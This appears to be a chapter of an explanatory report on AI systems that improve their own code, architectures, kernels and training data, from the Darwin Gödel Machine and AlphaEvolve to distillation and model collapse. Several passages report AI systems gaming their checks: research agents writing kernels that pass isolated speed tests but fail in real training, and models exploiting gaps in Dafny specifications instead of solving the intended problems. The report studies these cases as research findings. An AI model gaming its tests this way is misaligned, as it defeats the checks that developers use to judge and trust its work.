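1. A selection rule picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the records of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
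3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive along with its score, even if it did worse than its parent.

The selection rule favours agents that score well and have few working offspring. An agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and has n working offspring has the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

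and the probability of choosing it is its share of the total weight. An agent that solves half its tasks and already has nine working offspring has a weight of 0.05. One that solves a fifth of its tasks and has none has a weight of 0.047, so the search is almost as likely to return to the weaker agent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations each on SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. The agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench. Its Polyglot score rose from 14% to 38% on the tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full test. A human engineer might have made the same kinds of changes. For example, the agents learned to view and edit part of a file instead of the whole, and to try a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

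To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always start from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always start from the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

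The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad change could damage the only agent available to make the next change. Keeping weaker agents was also useful, because the best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that scored lower than their parents.

The version in which the original agent makes all the changes is the best test of whether the agents got better at making improvements. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full method. Roughly two fifths of the full method's gain on each test therefore depended on letting improved agents do the editing. More of the new agents could also still edit code under the full method (51.3%) than when the original agent made every change (32.5%). Three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the ten-point difference between the two versions on that test is probably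 not luck.

This is evidence of a limited kind of recursive improvement. The agents got better at carrying out changes, but o1, which chose the changes to try, never improved. People wrote the selection rule and the archive, and the agents could not edit either. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent with a higher coding score is better at modifying itself, on the grounds that self-modification is a coding task.

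Later systems relax some of these restrictions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform as a group. That measure is closer to what matters for recursive improvement than the agent's own score. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system can also edit the procedure that produces its changes, and its gains extend beyond a single field.

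The results also depended heavily on the base model. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent program from the SWE-bench run, which had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and tried it with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, while the starting program scored 19%. With o3-mini, the score rose only from 23% to 33%. The best program from the Polyglot run, which had used o3-mini for testing, raised the Claude models' scores by only a little more than a point. The search therefore found some generally useful changes and others that mainly compensated for one model's weaknesses.

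### Research agents that improve research agents

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) applied the idea to AI research itself. AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code for a task, such as training a model to make better predictions, within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's program and tests the new version on many such tasks.

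The two loops use different scores. The research agent sees a public score while it works, but its final solution gets a private score on data it has never seen. The outer loop accepts a new version only if its average private score beats the best so far, so the agent can't raise its private score simply by fitting its solutions to the public one. Because the budget is fixed, a higher private score must also come from a better method rather than more spending.

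The main run lasted eight days and tried 99 rewrites. It accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE-human, a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites.

Srikanth and colleagues then tried the agents on four tests that had played no part in the selection. ALE-Bench uses problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench uses machine learning competitions, FML-Bench uses real research code, and WeatherBench 2 requires improvements to a weather forecasting model. The numbers after the agents' names are the steps at which they appeared, and the margins are one standard error:

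| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE-0 (start) | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE-47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| AIDE-85 (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| AIDE-human | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent clearly beat the starting one on all four tests. Its lead over AIDE-human was large on ALE-Bench and WeatherBench 2, small on MLE-Bench and negligible on FML-Bench. Most of the improvement came by step 47, and after that the agent clearly improved only on ALE-Bench. This could be an early sign of diminishing returns, though one run is not enough to tell.

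The starting agent always worked on its best solution so far, and its prompts contained the full history of earlier attempts. The final agent divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious changes and complete rewrites, and favors those that have done well. Every five steps, it also tries a different strategy on its best solution. It uses short summaries instead of the full history, which made a typical prompt about 7 times shorter on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench, so the same budget can pay for more attempts.

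The rewrites also reduced cheating, although the grade did not measure it. Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. They counted it as cheating when a kernel ran faster in the isolated test but crashed or lost more than half of its speedup when used to train a real network. The cheating rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, while AIDE-human's rate was 39%. They could not tell which rewrites were responsible for the drop.

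All these results concern how well the agents do research tasks. During the main run, AIDE-human, rather than the improved agents, did all the rewriting. That made the run non-recursive by Yampolskiy's definition, much like systems that use an unchanging program to search for better algorithms.

Srikanth and colleagues tested the recursive step separately, in what they call an ignition test. They compared AIDE-47 with AIDE-human as the outer loop. Each did three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same research agent. Their average final grades were almost identical: 0.780 for AIDE-47 and 0.782 for AIDE-human. AIDE-47 got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for AIDE-human. Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because each did only three runs.

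AIDE-47 had higher average scores than AIDE-human on all four outside tests, but it was not clearly better at improving research agents, though a small advantage could have gone undetected. Even a tie has some significance, because engineers spent two years developing AIDE-human, while the outer loop found AIDE-47 in days. But AIDE-human made the rewrites that led to AIDE-47, so the engineers' work contributed to both. For gains to compound, each new agent would have to be better at improving agents than the one that made it, and this experiment did not show that.

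The base models did not change during any of these runs. Claude Opus 4.7 powered the outer loop and Gemini 3 Flash powered the research agents. The improvements also appeared with other models, GPT-5.4 in the FML-Bench test and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the weather test. But a new agent program can only make better use of what a model can already do. Zhang and colleagues suggest future agents could rewrite the code that trains their own base models. They did not try this with the Darwin Gödel Machine because training a base model takes so much compute. Even without training, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

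## Machine search for better networks and algorithms, from architecture search to AlphaEvolve

EURISKO and the Darwin Gödel Machine searched for improvements to their own code. Other programs search for better neural networks, or for faster software to train them. Their work is closer to building a successor, because developers can use the results in the next model.

### A network that designed other networks

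A neural network's architecture is its arrangement of layers and connections, which developers choose before they train the network's weights. Finding a good architecture used to take expert knowledge and a lot of trial and error. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) introduced a method in which a second neural network, called the controller, does the search. The main test was CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs to be sorted into ten classes.

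Networks for this task pass each image through layers of filters, small grids of numbers that respond to patterns such as edges. For each layer, the controller chose the filters' height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels each), the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64) and the earlier layers to connect to. The filter choices alone give 64 options per layer, or about 10²⁷ designs for a network of 15 layers. The search repeated four steps:

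1. The controller writes out a design one choice at a time. It assigns a probability to each option and draws one at random.
2. A program builds the network and trains it on 45,000 images.
3. The trained network classifies 5,000 other images. The cube of its accuracy is the controller's reward.
4. If the reward is above the recent average, an update to the controller's weights makes the choices in that design more likely. If it is below, the update makes them less likely.

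The update in the last step is a standard rule from reinforcement learning. For a batch of m designs, it moves the controller's weights θ in the direction

(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) × (Rₖ − b)

Here aₜ is the choice at step t of design k, P is the probability the controller assigned to that choice, Rₖ is the design's reward and b is a running average of earlier results. The term ∇ log P is the direction of change in θ that makes the choice more likely. The weights move in that direction if Rₖ is above b and in the opposite direction if it is below.

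The controller was tiny, with two layers of 35 units, but the trials required a lot of computing. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics chips (GPUs). The search took two weeks, according to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field.

The best design misclassified 4.47% of the test images. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer, which cut the error to 3.65%. The closest comparable human design, a version of DenseNet, had an error of 3.74% and was about 5% slower. Another version of DenseNet, which used a parameter-saving technique that Zoph and Le had not used, reached 3.46%. The controller's design was therefore about as good as the best human ones, but it beat the comparable DenseNet by 0.09 points only after Zoph and Le's change had lowered its error by 0.82 points.

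The controller became better at designing networks during the search, but the networks it designed could only classify images. None of them could serve as the next controller, so the process ended after one generation.

### Random search and who did the inventing

On a language task, Zoph and Le's controller found better designs than random search did. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, thought that researchers had generally made random search look too weak. On CIFAR-10, for example, one team had compared its method with a single random design and another with 24.

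Li and Talwalkar tested random search with a fairer budget. Their program drew designs at random, trained each one briefly, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated the selection. It tried more than 700 designs in nine GPU-days. The best network it found had an error rate of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading method that trains a controller.

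Those two figures are each method's best result. Over ten training runs, the random design averaged 3.03%, while DARTS, another leading method, averaged 2.78% with a similar budget. A version of random search that reduced training by sharing one set of weights across all designs averaged 2.85%. On a language task, this version did slightly better than DARTS in one run and slightly worse in another, and a hand-designed network beat both.

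People had also designed the space that all these methods searched. They had decided that each network would be a stack of repeated blocks, how many parts a block would have, and which operations it could use. If random choices within those limits do nearly as well as a trained controller's choices, people did most of the inventing when they set the limits. Lenat had done similar work for EURISKO when he divided its heuristics into slots. The machine mainly tested hundreds of designs and kept the best, and training it to choose what to try next added little.

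This conclusion applies most clearly to the later methods. Li and Talwalkar used the DARTS search space, which covers only the repeated block, whereas Zoph and Le's controller designed a whole network. Random search might have done worse in that larger space.

Li and Talwalkar also found that short training runs can rank networks in the wrong order. They trained four candidate networks from DARTS for 100 passes through the data and then for 600. The network with the lowest error after 100 passes had the highest after 600, and the best network after 600 had been third after 100.

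### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

An architecture search controller picks from a menu, but a language model can write any code it likes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, to improve programs. The user supplies a description of the problem, a working program with markers around the parts that may change, and a function that runs any version of the program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

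1. It picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background information from the user.
3. A Gemini model proposes a change, in the form of passages to replace and the new code to put there.
4. AlphaEvolve makes the change and scores the new program, starting with small, easy tests so that it wastes little time on failures.
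5. If the new program looks promising, it goes into the database and can become a parent.

Programs with high scores are more likely to become parents, but the database also keeps a variety of programs, much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. In the 2025 experiments, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash generated most of the proposals, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied a better one.

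The quality of the proposals clearly mattered in AlphaEvolve, unlike in the architecture searches. Results got worse when Novikov and colleagues used only a small model, left the background information out of the prompt, or always started from the original program. FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, needed millions of proposals and gained nothing from a larger model. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and does better with better models, so improving Gemini improves AlphaEvolve. A recursive process also requires AlphaEvolve to improve Gemini.

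People still define the problem, which can take hours or months. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that most of its experiments on open mathematical problems took a few hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. The quick cases were probably those with an obvious score, such as how many spheres can touch a central one.

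### AlphaEvolve's gains at Google

One of AlphaEvolve's first practical results was a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Each job needs some processor capacity and some memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half of its processors are idle, no further job can use those processors. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and m the fraction of its free memory. The rule gives the machine a score of

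−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the scheduling software favours the machine with the highest score. If a job would take half of each resource, the score is −3. If it would take 90% of the free processor capacity and 10% of the free memory, the score is about −10.1. The rule therefore avoids lopsided fits. AlphaEvolve found it with a simulator based on records of past workloads, and Google tested it on newer workloads before using it everywhere. On average it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

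AlphaEvolve contributed more directly to a successor by speeding up Gemini's training. It worked on the kernel (a program that runs on the chip) for multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. The kernel processes each matrix in smaller blocks called tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and the operations before and after, and Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule, scoring each candidate by the kernel's running time on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. For the search, Novikov and colleagues used half of a collection of matrix shapes from real use, and they kept the other half for testing.

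The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days, whereas engineers had needed months for this kind of tuning.

Amdahl's law shows how much of the training time the kernel must have taken. If the original training time is 1 and the kernel now runs 1.23 times as fast, then

0.99 = (1 − p) + p/1.23

p = 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.053

The kernel took about 5% of the training time, so even a kernel that ran instantly would have shortened training by only that much. (If "23% faster" means that its running time fell by 23%, the share was about 4%.) Novikov told VentureBeat, in *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, that the team tries to find critical pieces where a speedup will have the most impact. So people chose this target, and it was presumably one of the better ones.

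AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in a future TPU by removing unnecessary bits, though Google's other design software independently found the same redundancy later. In another test, AlphaEvolve made a kernel for running trained models 32% faster by editing code that a compiler had already optimised. A language model can evidently find improvements that aren't on a compiler's fixed list of optimisations.

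AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement in 56 years. The faster training came instead from the new tiling rule, which changed how the kernel divided up the work but not the mathematical operation it performed.

Novikov and colleagues call the gains for AlphaEvolve's own base models "moderate" and say that each cycle of the feedback loop takes months. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. It had also taken two days to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. The same report says the payments company Klarna made a much larger gain, using AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models.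 Google's engineers had probably left less room for improvement in Gemini's code than Klarna's had in theirs.

### AI-written code for AI chips

By 2026, many groups were using AI to write kernels. Kernels suit this kind of search because a slow, reliable version usually exists. A program can run the old and new kernels on the same inputs, check that the outputs agree, and time them.

The check has to be strict, because a kernel that skips part of the calculation can be very fast. The research agents that Srikanth and colleagues tested often produced kernels that did well in isolation but failed in real training. *AutoKernel* (2026) presents an agent that runs each new kernel through five stages of correctness tests before measuring its speed. The system also uses Amdahl's law to decide which kernel to work on, so it doesn't spend hours on one that takes up little of the total time.

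*KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that AI-written kernels at Meta ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast on some production workloads and took hours instead of weeks to develop. In one case, the system combined two operations so that intermediate results could stay on the chip. Human experts might have thought of the combination, but they would have needed a great deal of trial and error to find the exact tile sizes that made it worthwhile.

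A program that is faster on average can still be slower on some inputs. In *CAKE* (2026), an AI-written kernel for NVIDIA's B200 chip averaged 1.27 times the speed of the reference version across four matrix shapes, but was 6% slower on one small shape. A further round of search made it 2% faster on that shape and raised the average to 1.33 times.

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026) gives the most extensive account of a model improving its own software. GPT‑5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels that OpenAI uses to run its models for customers. This and the model's other work on kernels cut the cost of serving the models by 20%. OpenAI had trained GPT‑5.6 to write kernels in the programming languages Triton and Gluon, and had invested in tools to check the results.

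Turing Post, an AI newsletter, reports that OpenAI's engineers have been giving models more control over the hardware. Triton automatically makes many decisions about a chip. This helps most human programmers, but the models had become good enough that some of those decisions limited them. Gluon leaves more of these decisions to the programmer.

GPT‑5.6 Sol also improved its draft model, a small neural network that guesses the next several tokens (words or pieces of words). The main model checks all the guesses at once, which is quicker than producing each token in turn. GPT‑5.6 Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size, structure and features. It also launched and monitored the training, and stepped in when hardware failed or the training became unstable. The new draft model made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

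This was architecture search again, but a general-purpose model did the searching and also managed the training run. It ran hundreds of experiments, compared with Zoph and Le's 12,800 networks. Of all these systems, this one came closest to building a new AI, but the new network was only a helper. It speeds up the main model without affecting the quality of the answers, because the main model rejects any guess that doesn't match its own output.

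OpenAI writes that its efficiency gains "compound", meaning that savings in different parts of the system multiply. If one change cuts costs by 20% and another cuts the remainder by 10%, the final cost is 72% of the original. This is different from compounding across generations of AI. Turing Post similarly notes that faster code doesn't change a model's weights, so any claim that the model has become more capable needs separate evidence.

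### Why early systems do well at this, and why the gains stay small

A system with fairly poor ideas can succeed at this kind of work as long as each test takes little computing time. Suppose only one proposal in a thousand is an improvement. The chance that n proposals include at least one improvement is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 proposals. If each test takes a minute, 3,000 tests take 50 hours on one machine. If each takes four hours, the time Li and Talwalkar give for fully training one small CIFAR-10 network, they take 12,000 hours. Training a full-size language model for each of the 3,000 tests would be infeasible.

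The scores are also exact, so the system can tell whether a kernel is faster without research judgement. A bad proposal wastes only the time spent testing it. Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, surveys AI's progress on kernels and cautions that the work is unusually suited to AI because the results are easy to verify.

The same features help explain why the gains were small. A score that is exact and takes little compute usually measures one component, and one component usually accounts for a small part of the total time, as Gemini's kernel did. A chip's maximum speed also limits the gains. *AutoKernel*'s agent moves on once a kernel reaches 90% of that maximum, because even a perfect kernel would then be only 11% faster.

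Gains tend to shrink before that point too. *Aster* (2026) describes a search for a faster version of a kernel from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. The search started from the best program found in 94 earlier rounds and ran for 70 more. The final kernel took 1,114 microseconds, only 4% less than the 1,161 that another AI system had already achieved.

Each gain is also a one-time improvement. The scheduling rule still recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, but that share doesn't grow over time. New chips and architectures create more tuning work, since a rule that suits one chip may be wrong for the next. AI can repeat the tuning in days, which gives the developer a lasting benefit.

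Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of AI performance about threefold each year, mostly through many small changes. Reducing training time by the same factor in a year would take about 109 successive cuts of 1%, or roughly two a week. An automated system might find that many, but only if it could search a large part of the training process and people could supply a reliable score for each part.

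Even then, faster training alone would do little to speed up the search for the next improvement. If a year of searching cut training time by 1%, and this allowed 1% more experiments the following year and proportionally more discoveries, the next year's cut would be 1.01% instead of 1%. The extra gain is a hundredth of the original one, so k from the compiler example is about 0.01 here, far below the value of 1 at which gains could grow without limit.

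Novikov and colleagues suggest improving the successor more directly, by training the next base model to match what the current one achieves with AlphaEvolve's help. The new model could then reach similar solutions with less searching, and would probably make the next version of AlphaEvolve better too. Unlike the faster kernels, this training would change the model's weights.

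## Models that make training data for their successors

The proposal to train AlphaEvolve's next base model on what the current one achieves with search is an example of a wider practice, in which developers train one model on text that another produced.

Turning a language model's output into training data is simple, because both are text. Developers save what the older model writes, throw out the worst of it, and mix the rest with text written by people. Training then makes the new model more likely to produce each token of that text, given the tokens before it.

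*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Qwen2.5-VL, extracted the text from a huge collection of PDF files, and another, Qwen2.5, cleaned it up. Qwen2.5 and its mathematical and coding versions also wrote textbooks, questions with answers, and code. The extraction and the writing each produced trillions of tokens. The information in the extracted text came from the people who wrote the documents, but much of the information in the newly written text came from the older models. This raises the question of how a successor could learn more from that text than the older models had already learned.

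### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, which is usually larger or more specialised. The simplest version trains the student on the teacher's written answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports doing this with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the model's score rose from 0.76% to 3.43% after training on questions with final answers alone. Training on worked solutions from Gemini, Claude or GPT models raised it to between 52% and 55%, though some of that gain may come from learning the answer format the test expects. On MATH, a harder set, the student scored 11% after training on final answers and only 12% to 16% after training on worked solutions, so a good teacher's reasoning does not always help a small student much.

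On-policy distillation uses the student's own answers instead. The student writes a response, and the teacher assigns probabilities to the tokens that could have come next at each point. Let S(y) be the student's probability for token y and T(y) the teacher's. Training reduces the difference between them, which developers usually measure as

D = Σ S(y) ln(S(y) / T(y))

with the sum running over all possible tokens. If the student gives two tokens 0.5 each and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, D is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It reaches zero when the probabilities are the same. The student therefore gets a correction at every token, in situations that its own mistakes have led it into.

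Alibaba made six of the smaller Qwen3 models by distilling the two largest. This took a tenth of the GPU hours of the full four-stage training and gave better results. Distillation is an efficient way to make a smaller version of an existing model, but none of these six had to outperform the models they were distilled from.

By 2026, developers were also using distillation to combine several teachers into one student. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained separate experts in fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. The student then wrote answers to problems from all the fields, and training moved its probabilities towards those of the relevant expert. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with twelve, and *Motif 3* (2026) with seven.

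*Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that combining specialists is fairly easy when they all started from the same model. Even merging their weights without further training recovers most of what they gained. In *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) combined specialists this way and got a model that was more accurate on average than either one alone. The combined model kept most but not all of each specialist's gain, so its higher average came from covering both specialties. The specialists had already acquired their skills, mainly through reinforcement learning.

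### Keeping only the solutions that pass a check

A model can also write training material for its own next version, provided that something separates the good attempts from the bad. The best-known early method is the Self-Taught Reasoner, which *STaR* (2022) introduced. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer for many questions whose answers are already known.
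2. A program discards the attempts with wrong answers.
3. For each question it got wrong, the model sees the correct answer and tries to write reasoning that leads to it.
4. Developers train the model on the reasoning that reached correct answers, and the next round begins.

People supply the questions and answers but don't have to write the reasoning. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) points out that this removes the need for trusted worked solutions, which are much scarcer than answers.

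The method needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, couldn't get started even on arithmetic. The method also works badly when the right answer is easy to guess. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 30% of yes-or-no questions and guesses on the rest. It gets 65% of the answers right, but more than half of those (35 out of 65) are lucky guesses, and the bad reasoning behind them passes the filter. If the answer is a number with a thousand plausible values, lucky guesses make up only about 0.2% of what passes.

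Alibaba used a stricter filter for Qwen3. An earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote several solutions to each problem, and developers removed any with wrong answers, heavy repetition, obvious guesswork or a summary that contradicted the reasoning. When QwQ-32B failed repeatedly, human annotators checked its responses. In a later stage, a partly trained Qwen3 model generated solutions for its own further training, which is close to the original STaR.

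Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of check without first collecting good solutions. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a version in which a checker gives each of the model's attempts a reward of 1 or 0. Qwen3's largest model trained this way on only 3,995 problems, each paired with a checker. Over 170 training steps, its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.

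### AI feedback in place of human ratings

Many qualities of an answer, such as harmlessness and clarity, can't be checked against an answer key. Developers traditionally asked people to compare pairs of answers, then trained a reward model to predict their choices. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, replaced the human ratings of harmfulness with a short list of written principles. The model uses the principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and the revisions become training data. It also picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and the reward model learns from these choices.

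One of Anthropic's motives was to make changing the objective faster. When people do the rating, a new objective requires new ratings, but a team with a list of principles can edit the list and rerun the procedure.

Models now also grade answers in general training. For some Qwen3 tasks, the older Qwen2.5-72B graded Qwen3's responses against a reference answer. DeepSeek-V4 instead grades its own answers during training, using scoring guides provided by people and programs, and reinforcement learning improves both the grading and the answers. DeepSeek reports that this requires only a small set of human labels.

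The new information here comes mostly from the principles, scoring guides and reference answers, which the judge applies millions of times. This can work when recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, but a model that has learned a false claim will probably mark it correct when acting as judge. Training on that judgment would strengthen the error.

### Models that write tasks and graders

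A model learns little from problems it always solves, so reinforcement learning keeps needing new ones, and models write them. *RLVE* (2025) defines a training environment as a combination of a template, a program that generates problems, and a program that checks answers. In its example, the generator produces a random list of numbers, the model has to sort it, and the checker checks the order. Raising the difficulty setting makes the list longer.

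A model can write tasks that it couldn't reliably solve, because constructing a problem may be easier than solving it. For example, a program can multiply two large prime numbers to create a factoring problem, or add a bug to working software to create a repair problem. In both cases, the solution is known before the problem is created. An early system can therefore create difficult training tasks for a more capable successor, at least in fields where problems can be constructed from known solutions.

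Tasks for agents need more parts, which *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) lists as an instruction, a working environment, a reference solution, test scripts and a settings file. These have to agree, and a model that writes them separately may easily produce a test for something that isn't in the instruction. The method in *Envs-FORGE* (2026) has a model rewrite the instruction, files, solution and tests together, and keeps a task only if its solution passes its tests.

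*UI-Mate* (2026), which covers agents that operate ordinary computer programs, requires a grader to return 0 at the starting state and 1 at a reference finishing state. This check catches graders that are completely broken, but graders with subtler errors can pass. For example, if the task is to rename a file, a grader that checks only whether the old name is gone would pass, but it would also reward an agent that deleted the file. *UI-Mate* therefore includes a separate stage that tests graders for such errors and repairs them.

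Weak specifications have misled training even when the checker was a formal verifier. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets its specification. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were exploiting gaps in the specifications instead of solving the intended problems. After tasks with incomplete specifications were removed, further training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

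Model-written tasks can also be too easy. *AutoGym* (2026) reports that tasks a model writes in one pass often have convoluted wording but can be solved by models of similar ability. Developers can check a task's difficulty by having a model attempt it. According to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a preliminary version of Qwen3-VL attempted each image problem 16 times, and the team dropped any problem the model never got right.

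All four methods were standard by 2026, though STaR's filter is now mostly used as one step in a longer process. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 papers both describe distillation, automatic checks and models as judges. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) cites reports on five leading model families, including Qwen3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, as evidence that synthetic data is central to reinforcement learning for agents. It adds that the developers have not released this data or explained in detail how they made it, so outsiders can confirm that the practice is common but cannot tell how much it contributes.

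### When a student can exceed its teacher

A student model that only imitates its teacher's ordinary answers stops improving once it matches the teacher, and needs something more to surpass it. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from the chip company NVIDIA, notes that in on-policy distillation, a token adds nothing to the training signal when student and teacher agree on it. NVIDIA also found that some test scores peaked after a few steps of distillation and then fell.

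A checker can provide information that the model lacks. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten. Learning that a particular attempt is right gives −log₂(0.1), or about 3.3 bits, of information. In 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Training the next version on a correct attempt teaches it to solve the problem regularly. If the model always succeeds, the checker's verdict adds no information, and if it never succeeds, there is no correct attempt to train on. This is why Alibaba looked for problems that were as hard as possible but still learnable.

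Extra computation can help even without a checker, but it reinforces whichever answer the model already favours, whereas a checker can correct a wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 40%. If it makes 15 independent attempts and takes the majority answer, it is right about 79% of the time. A student trained on the majority answers could learn to do in one attempt what its teacher needed 15 to do. But if the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time and the wrong one the other 60%, the majority is right about 21% of the time, and the training makes the student worse.

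Students sometimes overtake their teachers. Qwen3-32B was trained partly on QwQ-32B's filtered solutions, then beat QwQ-32B on 17 of 23 tests, including AIME 2024 (81.4% to 79.5%). Qwen3-32B also had a better base model and its own reinforcement learning, so the filtered solutions can't explain all of the improvement. *Ask to Distill* (2026) gives a closer comparison, in which a model learns to write the questions most useful for distillation. The student scored about 35% on one coding test, just above its teacher's 33.7%, but stayed below the teacher on two others, at about 62% against 65.6% and 36% against 41%.

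A newer or more capable model is not always a better teacher. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) compares three Gemini models as teachers of the same student model, which was tested on website tasks. The student scored 36.2% with Gemini 3 Pro as teacher, 27.0% with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 24.9% with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. In *Ask to Distill*, training the weaker student model to write the questions helped more than using the stronger teacher model to write them. One experiment on each point is weak evidence, but both results suggest that teaching is a separate skill that developers have to measure and train.

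### Model collapse

If each generation of models trains on the previous generation's unfiltered output, quality can decline until the models are useless, which researchers call model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) credits the concept to Shumailov and colleagues, who analysed a simple case in which the "model" is a bell curve.

Start with a bell curve of variance 1. Draw 100 samples from it, fit a new bell curve to them, draw 100 samples from the new curve, and so on. The standard method of fitting, maximum likelihood, estimates the variance as the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Because samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, the estimate is a little too small on average:

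E[new variance] = (1 − 1/100) × old variance

After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. A typical run ends lower, at about 13%, because a few runs with unusually large variances raise the average. Correcting the formula for its bias keeps the average at 100%, but a typical run still falls to about 36%. This happens because each generation is fitted to only 100 samples. Values more than three standard deviations from the mean are so rare that about three quarters of such samples contain none, and the next curve makes them rarer still. A language model would similarly lose unusual words, styles and facts.

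Now suppose that each generation adds its 100 samples to a growing pool, which still includes the original data, and fits the next curve to the whole pool. At generation i, the new samples are only one part in i of the pool, and the expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/(100i²) instead of 1 − 1/100. These losses soon become negligible:

| Generations | Expected variance, data replaced | Expected variance, data accumulated |
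|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 98.4% |

However long the process continues, the accumulated version never falls below about 98.4%.

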